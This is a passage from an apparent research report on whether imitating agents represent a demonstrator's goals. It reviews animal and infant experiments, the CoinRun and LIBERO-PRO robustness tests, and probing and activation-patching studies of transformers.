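Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises among several agents in realistic simulations. They are right that the observer chooses the framework, but two observers who agree on the variables will both calculate a score of 0.19 for the mouse. Dennett claimed this kind of objectivity for the intentional stance.

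### Goals as inner states

Realists think the examiner's original question was a good one. On their view, having a goal means having an inner state that plays a certain causal role, and behaviour is only evidence of that state. Ned Block's conversation machine, which looks up all its replies, is meant to show that sensible behaviour can occur without the inner process that usually produces it.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version of this view suited to neural networks. A *propositional attitude* is a state such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Chalmers stresses that finding out which concepts are active in a system isn't enough. A system that believes a war has broken out and a system that aims to start one both represent a war, but their attitudes differ, and that difference matters a great deal.

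Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the move itself. Such a log doesn't require Fodor's language of thought. Chalmers avoids arguments about whether machines have minds by using a broader notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

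Most philosophical theories of what an inner state represents rely on one or both of two conditions. The state must correlate with the thing it represents (the *information* condition) or drive behaviour directed at that thing (the *use* condition). Researchers can test for information with probes, and for use by changing the state and watching what the system does. Chalmers describes work on a network trained to play the board game Othello, in which researchers used a probe to detect from the network's activity whether a given square held a black piece. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white piece, the network made moves that suited the change.

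That experiment concerns something like a belief. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals, because training a probe requires knowing the right answers in advance. Researchers can train a probe for Othello positions because they can see where the pieces are on the board, but they have no comparable way to look up a network's goals.

Imitators offer a partial way round this, because an experimenter can choose what the demonstrator wants. She can record a demonstrator that seeks cheese on some days and crackers on others, and train a probe to predict from the imitator's activity which food the demonstrator is seeking. A successful probe would show that the imitator has information about the demonstrator's objective, but she would still have to find out what the imitator does with it.

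### Criteria for a represented objective

Four testable criteria follow from the definition of a represented objective as an inner ranking of outcomes that the system uses to choose.

1. **The state varies with the objective.** When the demonstrator's ranking changes and the imitator has evidence of the change, the state changes to match. It stays the same when only the layout of the grid changes.
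2. **The system uses it in choosing.** If someone changes the state directly, the system's actions change in the way the new ranking implies.
3. **It serves across tasks.** One change to the state affects choices in many situations, including those with new walls or new ways to reach the food.
4. **It ranks outcomes.** The state settles what the system prefers to what, and does more than mark where a target lies.

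The criterion of use excludes information that a network stores but does not use to choose its moves. For example, a network might store the demonstrator's preferences because they help it predict something else.

The requirement to serve across tasks can be met to different degrees. Chalmers describes an experiment that edited a language model's stored fact about the Eiffel Tower to place it in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when prompted for the name of a tower in Rome. Editing an objective could likewise change behaviour on some tasks and not others. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which the goal is separable from the machinery that pursues it, from a "messy" kind. The planner's goal-directedness is clean, but a trained network's may well be messy.

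Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* also makes unity across situations important, but its condition concerns the mechanism behind the behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals. Bennett thinks it is right to explain this by a goal if no single physical mechanism accounts for just that range of behaviour. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. The condition is a good guide to when talk of goals is useful, but it would be a poor test for a stored objective. The planner would fail it, because its search program and stored value form a single mechanism that explains all its cheese-seeking, yet the planner is the clearest case we have of a represented objective.

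Ranking is the easiest criterion to overlook. The grid rule has to store the cheese's column somewhere to compare it with the agent's, and overwriting that number can send the agent to the wrong column from any starting point on the open grid. The number is therefore in use and works across many situations, but it represents a place rather than a ranking. Moving the cheese while the demonstrator's preferences stay the same reveals the difference, because the number will change and a stored ranking will not.

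Another test is to ask for a second choice. Suppose the imitator has one state for days when the demonstrator wants cheese, and the examiner removes the cheese but leaves a cracker and a nut. If the state is a ranking, it determines which of the two the imitator goes for, but if it only switches on a rule for reaching cheese, it has no bearing on that choice. A lookup table could also contain the right response to this test, so the second choice is evidence of a ranking only if changing the suspected state also changes the choice.

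These criteria also answer the objection from multiple realisability. They describe what a state does, so the state may be a number in one system and a pattern of activity over thousands of units in another. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) likewise proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information.

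Chalmers replies to the objection from externalism that one can often restrict attention to *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. One would describe the mouse's state as "the yellow thing around here" and leave open what the yellow thing is. Testing the mouse with a yellow sponge would then show whether it is searching for cheese or for anything yellow. No such test could distinguish going to the Evening Star from going to Venus, but predicting the astronaut's route does not require that distinction.

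### Knowing what someone wants

An imitator could meet all four criteria without wanting what the demonstrator wants. A box could store the demonstrator's ranking of foods, work out what an agent with that ranking would do, and then do it. This stored state varies with the demonstrator's objective, controls the box's moves in every grid and ranks outcomes. But the box uses it to model the demonstrator, and its own aim, if it has one, is to match the demonstrator's moves.

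A chess player who knows that her opponent wants to trap her queen uses that knowledge to choose moves that keep the queen safe. A system can likewise use a representation of a goal to pursue the goal, to copy someone who pursues it, or to prevent anyone from achieving it. Using a representation of an objective to choose actions is therefore not enough to show that a system has adopted the objective. The system would also have to judge its own options by that objective, even when doing so leads it to act differently from the demonstrator.

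The demonstrator's mistakes provide such cases. Suppose the demonstrator always overlooks gaps in the bottom row of a wall and takes a longer route. A box that models the demonstrator well will also take the longer route, while one that has adopted the objective and can see the gap will go through it. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, the two boxes may act alike everywhere. Telling them apart would then require looking inside for a separate step that predicts the demonstrator, or disconnecting that step to see whether the box still heads for the cheese.

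The title question of this report is about representation, so the modelling box counts, because it represents its demonstrator's objective and uses it to act. But the difference between modelling an objective and wanting it could be decisive for predicting what the box will do when there is no longer anyone to imitate.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Dennett and Block could agree on every fact about the 1.9-gigabyte table, including what it stores, how it finds a row, and what it will do in every grid. If they still disagreed about whether it wants the cheese, no observation would settle the matter, because they would be using "wants" for different things. Chalmers similarly thinks that there are several notions close to belief, and that arguments about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. Whether a thermostat has goals seems to be the same sort of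 question.

Other disagreements lead to different predictions. If a box contains a represented objective, one well-chosen internal change should redirect it in many grids at once, whereas a table would need many changes. The unaltered box's policy doesn't reveal this difference, so an observer who sees only inputs and outputs couldn't detect it.

Dennett's claim about Ella also depends on facts that someone might discover. He says that rival interpretations can remain equally good if Fodor is wrong and no cleaner version of the pattern exists in her brain to explain it. Suppose neuroscientists found a single state there that met the four criteria and fitted Brown's account. Brown could then predict how altering that state would change Ella's choices, but Jones could not, even though both had made equal money from predicting her ordinary behaviour.

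## Behavioural dissociations, and the policies that pass them anyway

The explanations "it wants the cheese" and "it compares columns, then rows" predict the same move on every open grid. An examiner who can't inspect the imitator's internals can test between them by setting up a situation in which they predict different moves. This kind of test is called a *behavioural dissociation*. The wall in the middle row and the spoiled cheese were both examples.

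A good dissociation also has to use a change that is new to the subject, which might otherwise have learned the right response directly. It needs a control group that goes through everything except the change that matters, so that a general upset such as sickness isn't mistaken for the predicted effect. Even then, the test rules out only the account that made the wrong prediction, and a more elaborate version of that account may still fit the result. Psychologists have run such tests on rats, birds, apes and infants for decades, and their critics have become very good at finding these more elaborate versions.

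### Spoiling the food

A rat that presses a lever for food might press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or the food might have strengthened a link between the lever and pressing, so that the rat presses without anticipating anything. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with an injection that made them ill. For the experimental group, this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group, it was the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food for it.

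Withholding the food during the test is essential, because if pressing had produced the disgusting food, even a rat with a simple habit could have learned to stop. The control group matters too, because its rats had been just as ill. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less. Further tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. A bare link between lever and pressing can't explain the difference in pressing, since that link didn't change between training and test.

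A rat may work less for food that has become disgusting without taking any account of what its actions lead to. Places where food appears attract hungry rats, and that attraction may fade when the food becomes disgusting. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found signs of both this process and sensitivity to what actions lead to. Their 16 thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get sugar water. The experimenters made half of the rats ill straight after their only session with sugar, and the other half six hours later, which was too late to put them off it. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had been made ill straight away did less of the second action, the one closest to the sugar, but just as much of the first. In another experiment,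 all the rats were made ill straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first action and left the second unchanged.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that an automatic pull towards food influences the last step, while a stored value controls the earlier one, and that the rat updates this value only when it tastes the food again. In a devaluation test, a drop in pressing may therefore come from the automatic pull. A steady rate doesn't prove that there is no stored value, because the value may be out of date, as it was for the planner that walked to the bad cheese because it never received the information that the cheese was bad.

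The mechanism can also change with practice. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that rats that can press freely throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, and then keep pressing even when the food has been devalued so that they would refuse to eat it. But when Bouton's group made food available only during a 30-second tone, devaluation still reduced pressing after about 1,054 rewarded presses. A habit did form when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of the tones did, although both groups had learned to press when they heard the tone. Bouton suggests that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable.

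### Pigeons that copy

Researchers have also tried devaluation on imitators. In *Imitative learning of stimulus-response and response-outcome associations in pigeons* (Saggerson, George and Honey, 2005), pigeons watched a demonstrator peck a plate for food under, say, a red light and step on it for food under a green light. The observers then received free food under the red light and none under the green. When they later had the plate to themselves, without coloured lights or food, they stepped less than they pecked. Apparently they had learned by watching that stepping leads to food under the green light, and had stopped valuing that food.

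But McGregor, Saggerson and colleagues (2006), in *Blind imitation in pigeons, Columba livia*, point out that the birds could have learned something simpler. While watching, they might have linked the green light to stepping without learning what the stepping was for. Seeing the green light again without getting food would then weaken that link, leaving the link between the red light and pecking stronger in the test. This explanation predicts the result that Saggerson and colleagues found, and it doesn't require the birds to expect an outcome.

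McGregor and colleagues went on to show that pigeons will copy an action that achieves nothing. They trained 16 birds both to peck and to step for food. Each bird then spent ten minutes watching a demonstrator do one or the other, about 180 times, without reward. In an unrewarded test straight afterwards, pecks made up a larger share of responses among the birds that had watched pecking than among those that had watched stepping. In a second experiment, observers copied a demonstrator that rarely got food as strongly as one that got food every time. So the pigeons can copy without regard to results, though this doesn't rule out that they sometimes copy for an outcome.

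Japanese quail seem more selective. In an experiment that Papineau and Heyes discuss in *Rational or associative?*, quail copied a demonstrator's pecking or stepping only if they had seen it get food. Each group had only five birds, though, and McGregor and colleagues note that the birds with unrewarded demonstrators also tended to copy, though not significantly. The natural explanation is that the observers wanted food and thought that the same action would get it. Papineau and Heyes offer another. Quail usually feed in company, so the sight of another bird eating may itself have become rewarding. If quail also tend to mimic, an observer's urge to peck while watching a pecking bird will be followed by this small reward only when the demonstrator eats.

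Papineau and Heyes propose a devaluation test to separate the two explanations, but they show that another associative account could still explain a pass. In that account, the observer learns a link between pecking and red food, and its later distaste for red food blocks the pecking. They see little point in arguing about whether such a bird is "rational" or "associative", and would rather ask how it works. By the definitions used here, this last account already includes most of what was in dispute, because it has an internal state that stands for an outcome, a value for that outcome that can change, and an effect of that value on what the bird does.

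These experiments change what the observer wants, not what the demonstrator wants, so they test something slightly different from the title question. A pigeon that passed for the right reason would need to know what the copied action leads to and which foods it prefers itself, but not which foods the demonstrator prefers. To test whether an imitator represents the demonstrator's preferences, an experimenter would have to change those preferences, let the imitator find out, and see whether its copying changes.

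### Habits that look like plans

The *two-step task* is a popular way to detect planning in people. On each trial the subject chooses action A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials it is the other way round. In either state the subject makes another choice, which may produce a reward. The chances of reward drift between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

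The most informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose the subject chooses A, ends up in *b* by a rare transition, and wins. A subject who simply repeats what worked becomes more likely to choose A again, as after any reward. A subject who plans becomes more likely to switch to B, because the win makes *b* worth reaching and B usually leads there.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents of known types to see whether this test could fool an experimenter. In the original task, planning gave almost no advantage, so animals are unlikely to make the effort. A planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple habit on 55.8%, where chance gives 50%. They therefore examined a reduced version of the kind that researchers might give to animals. In this version, the usual transition happens 80% of the time, each second state offers only one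 action, and the chance of reward is 80% in one state and 20% in the other, swapping every 50 trials. The planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple habit on 59.4%. A subject that always knew which state was better would win on 68%.

The changes that made planning worthwhile also made it easier to mimic, and even the simple habitual agent now showed the planner's pattern. When it strongly preferred one action, that action was usually the right one, and right actions produce more rewards after usual transitions and more failures after rare ones. Trials with those outcomes therefore came disproportionately from times when the agent was already likely to repeat its choice. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning with a statistical correction for whether the choice had been the right one.

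Two other strategies were harder to detect. The *reward-as-cue* agent chooses A if the last trial ended in a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and B otherwise. It learns a fixed response to each of these four possible outcomes by trial and error. Since the last outcome indicates the better state about 80% of the time, the agent should win on roughly 60% of trials. It passes the corrected test, but an analysis of several earlier trials exposes it, because its choices depend only on the latest one.

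The *latent-state* agent keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better, and has one fixed response for each answer. If it starts with even odds, one reward in *a* raises its estimate that *a* is better to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. It never works out where an action will lead. Yet its rewards were not significantly different from the planner's, and it passed every one of these tests in the reduced task:

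| Agent | Looks like a planner in the simple test? | After the correction? | When the analysis covers earlier trials? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple habit | Yes | No | No |
| Reward-as-cue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latent-state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Akam and colleagues could still tell the latent-state agent from the planner by fitting a model of each to the choices and comparing the fits. But they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, and each simulated agent matched one of the candidate models exactly. A person in the original task makes only about 200 choices, and animals and people are unlikely to match any model exactly.

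This doesn't overturn most of the human results. Experimenters usually explain the task's structure to people in advance, and a subject would need long practice through many swaps to discover habits that mimic planning. Such habits are a greater concern in animals, which typically train for a long time before recordings begin.

Akam and colleagues suggested a better dissociation, in which the usual transitions also change from time to time, so that A leads mostly to *b* for a while. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this kind. A reward in *a* no longer implies that the subject should choose A. A latent-state agent can still pass, but it has to track both where the rewards are and which action leads there, which makes four combinations instead of two. Akam and colleagues already call the two-state version "a form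 of world model", and the four-state version is closer to one, so a latent-state agent that passes the improved test is also more like a planner.

### Finishing what someone else failed to do

In the best-known experiment on infants, an adult tries three times to hang a loop on a prong, and each time the loop misses and drops to the table. An infant who copies movements should drop the loop beside the prong. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, found that 18-month-olds instead hung it up, and that they completed such acts as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed. Infants who had only watched the adult handle the objects completed the acts less often. In a further experiment, mechanical pincers pulled at a toy dumbbell and slipped off without separating it. Infants who watched the pincers pulled the toy apart less often than infants who watched a person fail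 in the same way. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds infer what a person is trying to do.

This design addresses the title question more directly than devaluation does, because the infants produce the outcome that the demonstrator wanted but never achieved. Behavioural cloning on the same failed attempts would penalise a system for getting the loop onto the prong, since success doesn't match the recorded movement.

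However, the failed attempts also bring the loop right up to the prong, and an infant who notices this and enjoys fitting things together may put the loop on the prong without inferring the adult's intention. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, tested this idea with infants of about 19 months. In one new condition, a screen hid the adult's actions, so the infants saw the objects only at the start and at the end. In another, they saw the relevant parts next to each other, but neither a success nor a failed attempt. In a 20-second response period, both groups completed as many of the acts as infants who had seen the failed attempts. When Huang and colleagues counted only each infant's first action, those who had seen the complete demonstration did better.

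So the infants may not have needed to infer an intention. But groups with similar scores needn't have reached them in the same way, and the groups were small, with 40 infants divided among four conditions in the first of the two experiments. An explanation based only on the objects also needs an extra assumption to account for the pincers, which moved the dumbbell much as the person did, such as that the strange device distracted the infants. Neither account has been ruled out, and each explains some of the results more easily than the other.

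### Clear boxes

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten reported a test of copying in which they showed young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box with a stick. The demonstration included poking the stick into a hole in the top, which was useless because a barrier inside the box separated that hole from the food. The chimpanzees copied the useless actions along with the useful ones when the box was opaque, but mostly left out the useless ones when it was clear and they could see the barrier.

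The result counts against pure copying of movements, since the demonstrated movements were the same for both boxes. It doesn't show that the chimpanzees represented the demonstrator's objective, because they wanted the food themselves, and a rule such as "only poke where the stick can get near the food" would produce the same behaviour.

Horner and Whiten gave the same boxes to three- and four-year-old children, who copied the useless actions even when the box was transparent. This doesn't show that the children didn't know what the box was for, because they may have wanted to do it the adult's way or assumed that the adult had a reason. A subject can therefore fail a dissociation because it has an additional objective that the experimenter left out. The same problem arose with the horizontal-first demonstrator.

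*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) reviews experiments with the *trap-tube task*, in which an animal has to push food out of a clear tube with a stick without dropping it into a trap. An animal might succeed by following a distance rule, such as always inserting the stick at the end further from the food, without understanding the trap. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end almost at once in several arrangements, which makes a simple distance rule unlikely, but researchers still disagree about whether the chimpanzees understood what the stick would do.

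### Reading minds or reading behaviour

The longest argument about a rival explanation that experiments have not ruled out concerns whether chimpanzees know what others can see. In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food. The low-ranking chimpanzee preferred the piece that a barrier hid from the dominant one. The obvious explanation is that it knew what the dominant chimpanzee could see.

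Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected that no experiment of this type could demonstrate mindreading. A chimpanzee has to infer that another sees the food from something observable, such as the other's face pointing towards it with nothing in between. But the chimpanzee could also have learned that a rival in that position tends to take the food, and could act on this directly. The mindreading account goes from the cue to an inferred mental state and then to a prediction, while the alternative omits the mental state. Both accounts can appeal to any cue the experimenter uses.

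Povinelli and Vonk favoured a test based on private experience, which Cecilia Heyes had proposed in 1998. The chimpanzee tries on two visors that look different from outside, one it can see through and one it can't. Then it meets others wearing them. It has never watched anyone behave in a visor, so it has no behaviour to generalise from, but it knows what wearing each one is like.

The philosopher Robert Lurz argued that a behaviour reader could pass even this test. It might learn from its own experience that one visor blocks the line between its eyes and an object, and expect others whose line is blocked not to respond to it. This requires tracking a geometrical relation but no idea of seeing. In *Mindreading Animals* (2011), Lurz proposed tests that depend on how things look, such as placing food behind a transparent sheet that changes the food's apparent size or colour. The line to the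 food is clear, but an animal that knows what the sheet does should expect others to be misled.

In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested whether great apes use their own experience of a barrier to anticipate where an actor will search. The barrier looked opaque from a distance, but some apes had learned that they could see through it close up, while others had found it opaque close up too. All the apes then watched an actor behind the barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards the object's original location, as if they expected the actor to search there. This rules out a behaviour reader that relies on what it has seen others do behind such barriers. Lurz's version, which generalises from its own blocked lines of sight, could still explain the result.

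Povinelli and Vonk's argument has the same form as the gap between policy and mechanism, and it is correct within its limits. But an animal that uses its own experience to predict how an unfamiliar barrier will affect someone else is a much more sophisticated behaviour reader than one that flees from faces. The argument became less damaging each time experimenters forced a change in the rival behaviour-reading explanation.

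### Choosing whom to copy

People can be tested more directly on whether they use a demonstrator's objective when they decide what to copy. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had 150 adults move through small grids on a screen and collect coloured gems for points. Two simulated agents went first. One had the same reward function as the participant and the other had a different one. After the participants had watched both agents choose among gems of known value, the experimenters changed the conditions:

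| Situation | Participants who followed the agent with the same rewards |
| --- | --- |
| The gems' locations are hidden | 63 of 72, then 63 of 72 |
| The gems are new and their values unknown | 50 of 72, then 55 of 72 |
| The gems and the agents are both new | 52 of 78, then 41 of 78 |

Indiscriminate copying would have produced an even split. A slightly better rule is "follow the shape that went for my best gem last time". That explains the first row easily, and the second if people keep following the same shape out of loyalty. It doesn't explain the third, because participants had never seen the new agents choose among gems of known value. They had only seen each new agent make the same choices as one of the old ones. To pass, they had to work out that a new agent probably shared their tastes if it chose like an old agent that did.

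The third row is also the weakest. Its first figure is well above chance but its second is not, perhaps because some people wanted to find out what the other gem was worth. Only 16 of the 78 participants mentioned following the agent that resembled the earlier one, though those 16 averaged 155 points and the others 135. Taylor-Davies and colleagues also acknowledge a rival explanation that fits all three rows, which is that participants may have thought the agents differed in competence rather than in tastes. The instructions said that the agents were equally capable, but the experiment did not test whether participants believed this. Demonstrators that sometimes fail to get what they want would help to separate the two explanations, because participants could then choose between following a clumsy agent that shares their tastes and a skilful one that does not.

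### Running past the coin, grasping at nothing

The standard example from AI is CoinRun, a platform game. Langosco and colleagues, who reported the maze agents that ignored the cheese, also trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. Throughout training, an agent trying to get the coin would therefore behave the same way as one trying to reach the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping over the obstacles.

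That rules out "get the coin" as a description of what those agents generally pursue. It doesn't show that they had stored the right-hand end as a goal, because a reactive policy of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it. But those agents had already seen moved coins in training, so reaching one was weaker evidence about what they had learned.

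The CoinRun agents learned by reinforcement and had no demonstrator. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) applies similar changes to robot policies that learn from demonstrations. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks, such as picking up a named object and putting it in a given place. Models that act on camera images and a written instruction were trained on recorded demonstrations of these tasks, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tests. When *LIBERO-PRO* varied the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions and the surroundings, success rates fell sharply, reaching zero in some conditions.

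A collapse like this could come from poor vision or clumsy control, so it reveals little about objectives. The models' responses to two substitutions are more informative. They still made the grasping motion when the experimenters replaced the target object with an irrelevant one, and they acted as before when the instruction was replaced with nonsense. Like the overtrained rat that presses for food it won't eat, the models kept performing an action that no longer served its purpose.

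Memorised movements explain the results with both the new object and the scrambled instruction. A model that represents "the bowl goes on the plate" might mistake the new object for a bowl, but the scrambled-instruction result would then need a separate explanation. The dissociation therefore counts heavily against the view that a represented objective controls these models' actions in the demonstrated scenes. This conclusion doesn't extend to imitators trained on more varied demonstrations, where a memorised movement would often have been wrong.

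### What a dissociation can exclude

A lookup table can contain any finite list of responses, including the correct ones for tests with spoiled food, moved coins, clear boxes and coloured visors. So no set of dissociations can rule out every policy that lacks a represented objective.

Heyes and Dickinson, who proposed criteria for deciding whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed, accept that nobody can test an attribution of belief in isolation, because one can always defend it against contrary evidence by changing a background assumption. They claim that their criteria are useful in practice, but not that they are logically conclusive.

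The test is useful because a table without any information about walls is unlikely to pass it by chance. Suppose the examiner knows that a box was trained only on open grids, and it makes the planner's move in all ten walled grids she gives it. If such a table would pick one of the four moves at random in each grid, its chance of passing is one in $4^{10}$, or about one in a million. So if she had considered the table a thousand times more likely than a planner before the test, she should now consider the planner about a thousand times more likely than the table.

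A critic can describe a table that contains all ten right moves and so fits the results perfectly. But for each such table, 1,048,575 others fit the training data equally well and fail at least one test, and the critic chose this one after seeing the answers. Unless something in the training could have put those ten moves into the table, it should get only about a millionth of the tables' combined probability. The results support the planner more strongly because it predicted all ten moves in advance.

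This argument works only against rivals that someone has to build to fit the results. A simple rule such as "if blocked, slide along the wall until the way is clear" might also have predicted all ten moves in advance. The ten tests give no evidence against that rule, so the examiner needs a new grid, perhaps with a dead end, where sliding and planning lead to different moves. The latent-state agent is a serious rival for the same reason. It is a natural way to do well at the reduced two-step task, and a subject with enough practice could easily arrive at it without anyone designing it to deceive.

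How a rival explanation came to fit a result is therefore as important as whether it fits. *What can associative learning do for planning?* used a general model of associative learning to simulate published planning experiments with apes and ravens, and reproduced the main patterns. Because the model wasn't made specially for those experiments, it is a serious alternative to planning as an explanation of the results.

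Torresan and Baltieri describe a less impressive way of rescuing a theory. In *backward blocking*, an animal learns that a light and a tone together predict food, and then that the light alone does. Afterwards it responds less to the tone, even though the tone was absent while it learned about the light alone. Traditional associative theories couldn't explain this, because in them the strength of an association changes only when its cue is present. Revised versions can, but they need so much extra information processing that it is unclear whether they are still associative theories.

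The hardest condition to meet when testing an imitator is that the tested change was absent from its training. The demonstrator responds well to many changes, and an imitator that has seen those responses can copy them. If the recordings include days when the cheese was bad, the imitator can avoid bad cheese by copying, just as the 1.9-gigabyte table went round walls. The problem is severe for a language model, because its training text probably includes descriptions of the two-step task, Meltzoff's infant experiments and the chimpanzee box experiments, along with the right answers.

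An experimenter who controls the demonstrations can do better. She can leave out every example of bad cheese, teach the imitator separately that the demonstrator no longer likes cheese, and then test it on new grids. She can also work out beforehand which reactive rules the training would have favoured and choose grids where those rules give the wrong moves. If the imitator still does what the demonstrator's new ranking implies, a rival explanation without that ranking would need some other state that changed when the imitator learned of the new preference and that redirected its moves on all those grids. She would still need the second-choice test to help distinguish a ranking from a switch.

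## Goals and plans found inside imitators

The tests described so far examine only the imitator's behaviour. If the imitator is a neural network, whoever runs it can also record and overwrite any number it computes. Researchers have used this access to look for goals and plans inside networks that learned by copying. They have found some of both, although these do not always determine what the network does.

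### Reading a network and changing it

Most of the networks in this section are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as words or the squares of a chessboard, and keeps a long list of numbers for each piece. Each layer updates these lists, and the final lists determine the output. The numbers at a given layer are called the network's *activity* at that layer.

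To build a probe, researchers run the network on many situations, record its activity $e$ at one layer, and label each recording with the quantity they are looking for, such as the food the demonstrator was after. They then fit a table of weights $U$ so that

$$p(g \mid e) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ue)_g$$

is high for the right label $g$. The product $Ue$ gives each possible label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Finally, they test the probe on recordings that it has not seen.

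This is a *linear* probe, which can only add up weighted numbers. Some researchers instead use a small neural network, which can extract more information but may also compute things that the network under study never does. If the activity contains the agent's column and the cheese's column, such a probe can compare them and output the right move, even if the network never compares them. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and by testing whether bigger probes keep doing better. But even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

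To test for use, researchers have to change the activity. A common method is *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on a situation and note its output.
2. Run it on an altered version that calls for a different output, and record the activity.
3. Run it on the first situation again, but overwrite one part of its activity with the recording from the altered version.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the outputs.

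If overwriting part of a network changes its output, that part carried something the output depended on. *Ablation* overwrites the part with zeros, and *steering* applies a change that researchers designed or trained. Researchers often measure the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the original output. A crude intervention can change an output just by breaking the network, so a good experiment also includes similar changes in places that shouldn't matter.

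### Demonstrators whose goals nobody labelled

An experiment in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) is similar to the one with cheese days and cracker days. The demonstrator moved around a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, all placed at random. It had to step on the colours in a set order. The colours came in four fixed pairs. Each pair was a subgoal, and each of the 16 tasks was a sequence of three subgoals.

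A six-layer transformer learned to predict the demonstrator's next move and the next picture of the grid from everything that had happened so far. The recordings contained no rewards or task label.

A linear probe on the early layers identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Roughly halfway through the network, its accuracy jumped to about 50%. That is better than it sounds, because nobody could know where the demonstrator is heading when it sets out. As the demonstrator moved and revealed more about its destination, the probe assigned more probability to the right subgoal.

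Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained a small *controller* for each subgoal $g$, which changes the activity at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

This time each step of the recordings was labelled with its subgoal, and training adjusted $U^{(g)}$ to make the demonstrator's moves towards $g$ more likely. The test task had six subgoals, twice as many as any training task. In training, the demonstrator had never gone directly from any of these subgoals to the one that followed it in the test. Left to pick its own moves, the network had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing such a task. When the experimenters switched on the right controllers in the right order, it succeeded at a high rate. The method also worked on a simulated four-legged robot, where the imitator had to control eight joints.

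The controllers worked best in the middle of the network. In the last layers, probes could still decode the subgoal, but changing the activity had less effect, presumably because the network had by then turned most of the subgoal into a particular move. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where a variable most affects behaviour.

### Revealing a goal or installing one

The controllers show that an outsider can steer this network to any of the four subgoals. It is less clear whether the network steers itself in the same way. The controllers were trained using the goal labels, and the training favoured any change that produced the right moves. Suppose the network had no variable for the subgoal, only four sets of habits, one for each pair of colours. A controller could learn to suppress three of them, and the agent would behave just as it did in the experiment.

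The skill of reaching each pair of colours must come from the network, because the controller applies the same simple operation at every step towards a subgoal, which is not enough to find a way round walls in a new layout. It is unclear whether the network already had a mechanism for selecting among these skills or the controller added one.

Controllers generally worked better on networks that had trained longer. This fits the idea that training builds a goal variable, but it could also happen if training only improved navigation skills.

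A version without labels provides stronger evidence. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to choose the controllers. In training it had access to each whole recording, including the future, and it had to improve the predicted moves while passing on as little information as possible. It learned to change controllers almost exactly when the demonstrator changed subgoals. When they trained the two networks together instead, the metacontroller usually made only one switch, at the start of a recording. Its switches therefore matched the subgoals only when the first network had already learned to predict the demonstrator by itself.

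They also collected the metacontroller settings that were active when the robot reached a given colour, and applied them partway through runs in other layouts. The robot then reached the colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the intervention. For a step between two colours that the demonstrator never made, success rose from 10% to 24%. These effects are modest. The settings came from noisy samples, and the demonstrators rarely turned back halfway, so the network had few examples of this behaviour to learn from.

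A cleaner test would use only activity that the network produces unaided. An experimenter could record the network's activity while it follows a demonstrator heading for one pair of colours, copy the part that the probe reads into a run where the demonstrator is heading for another pair, and see where the predicted moves lead. Unlike a controller, which can introduce a new way of choosing, the copied activity can only use one that the network already has.

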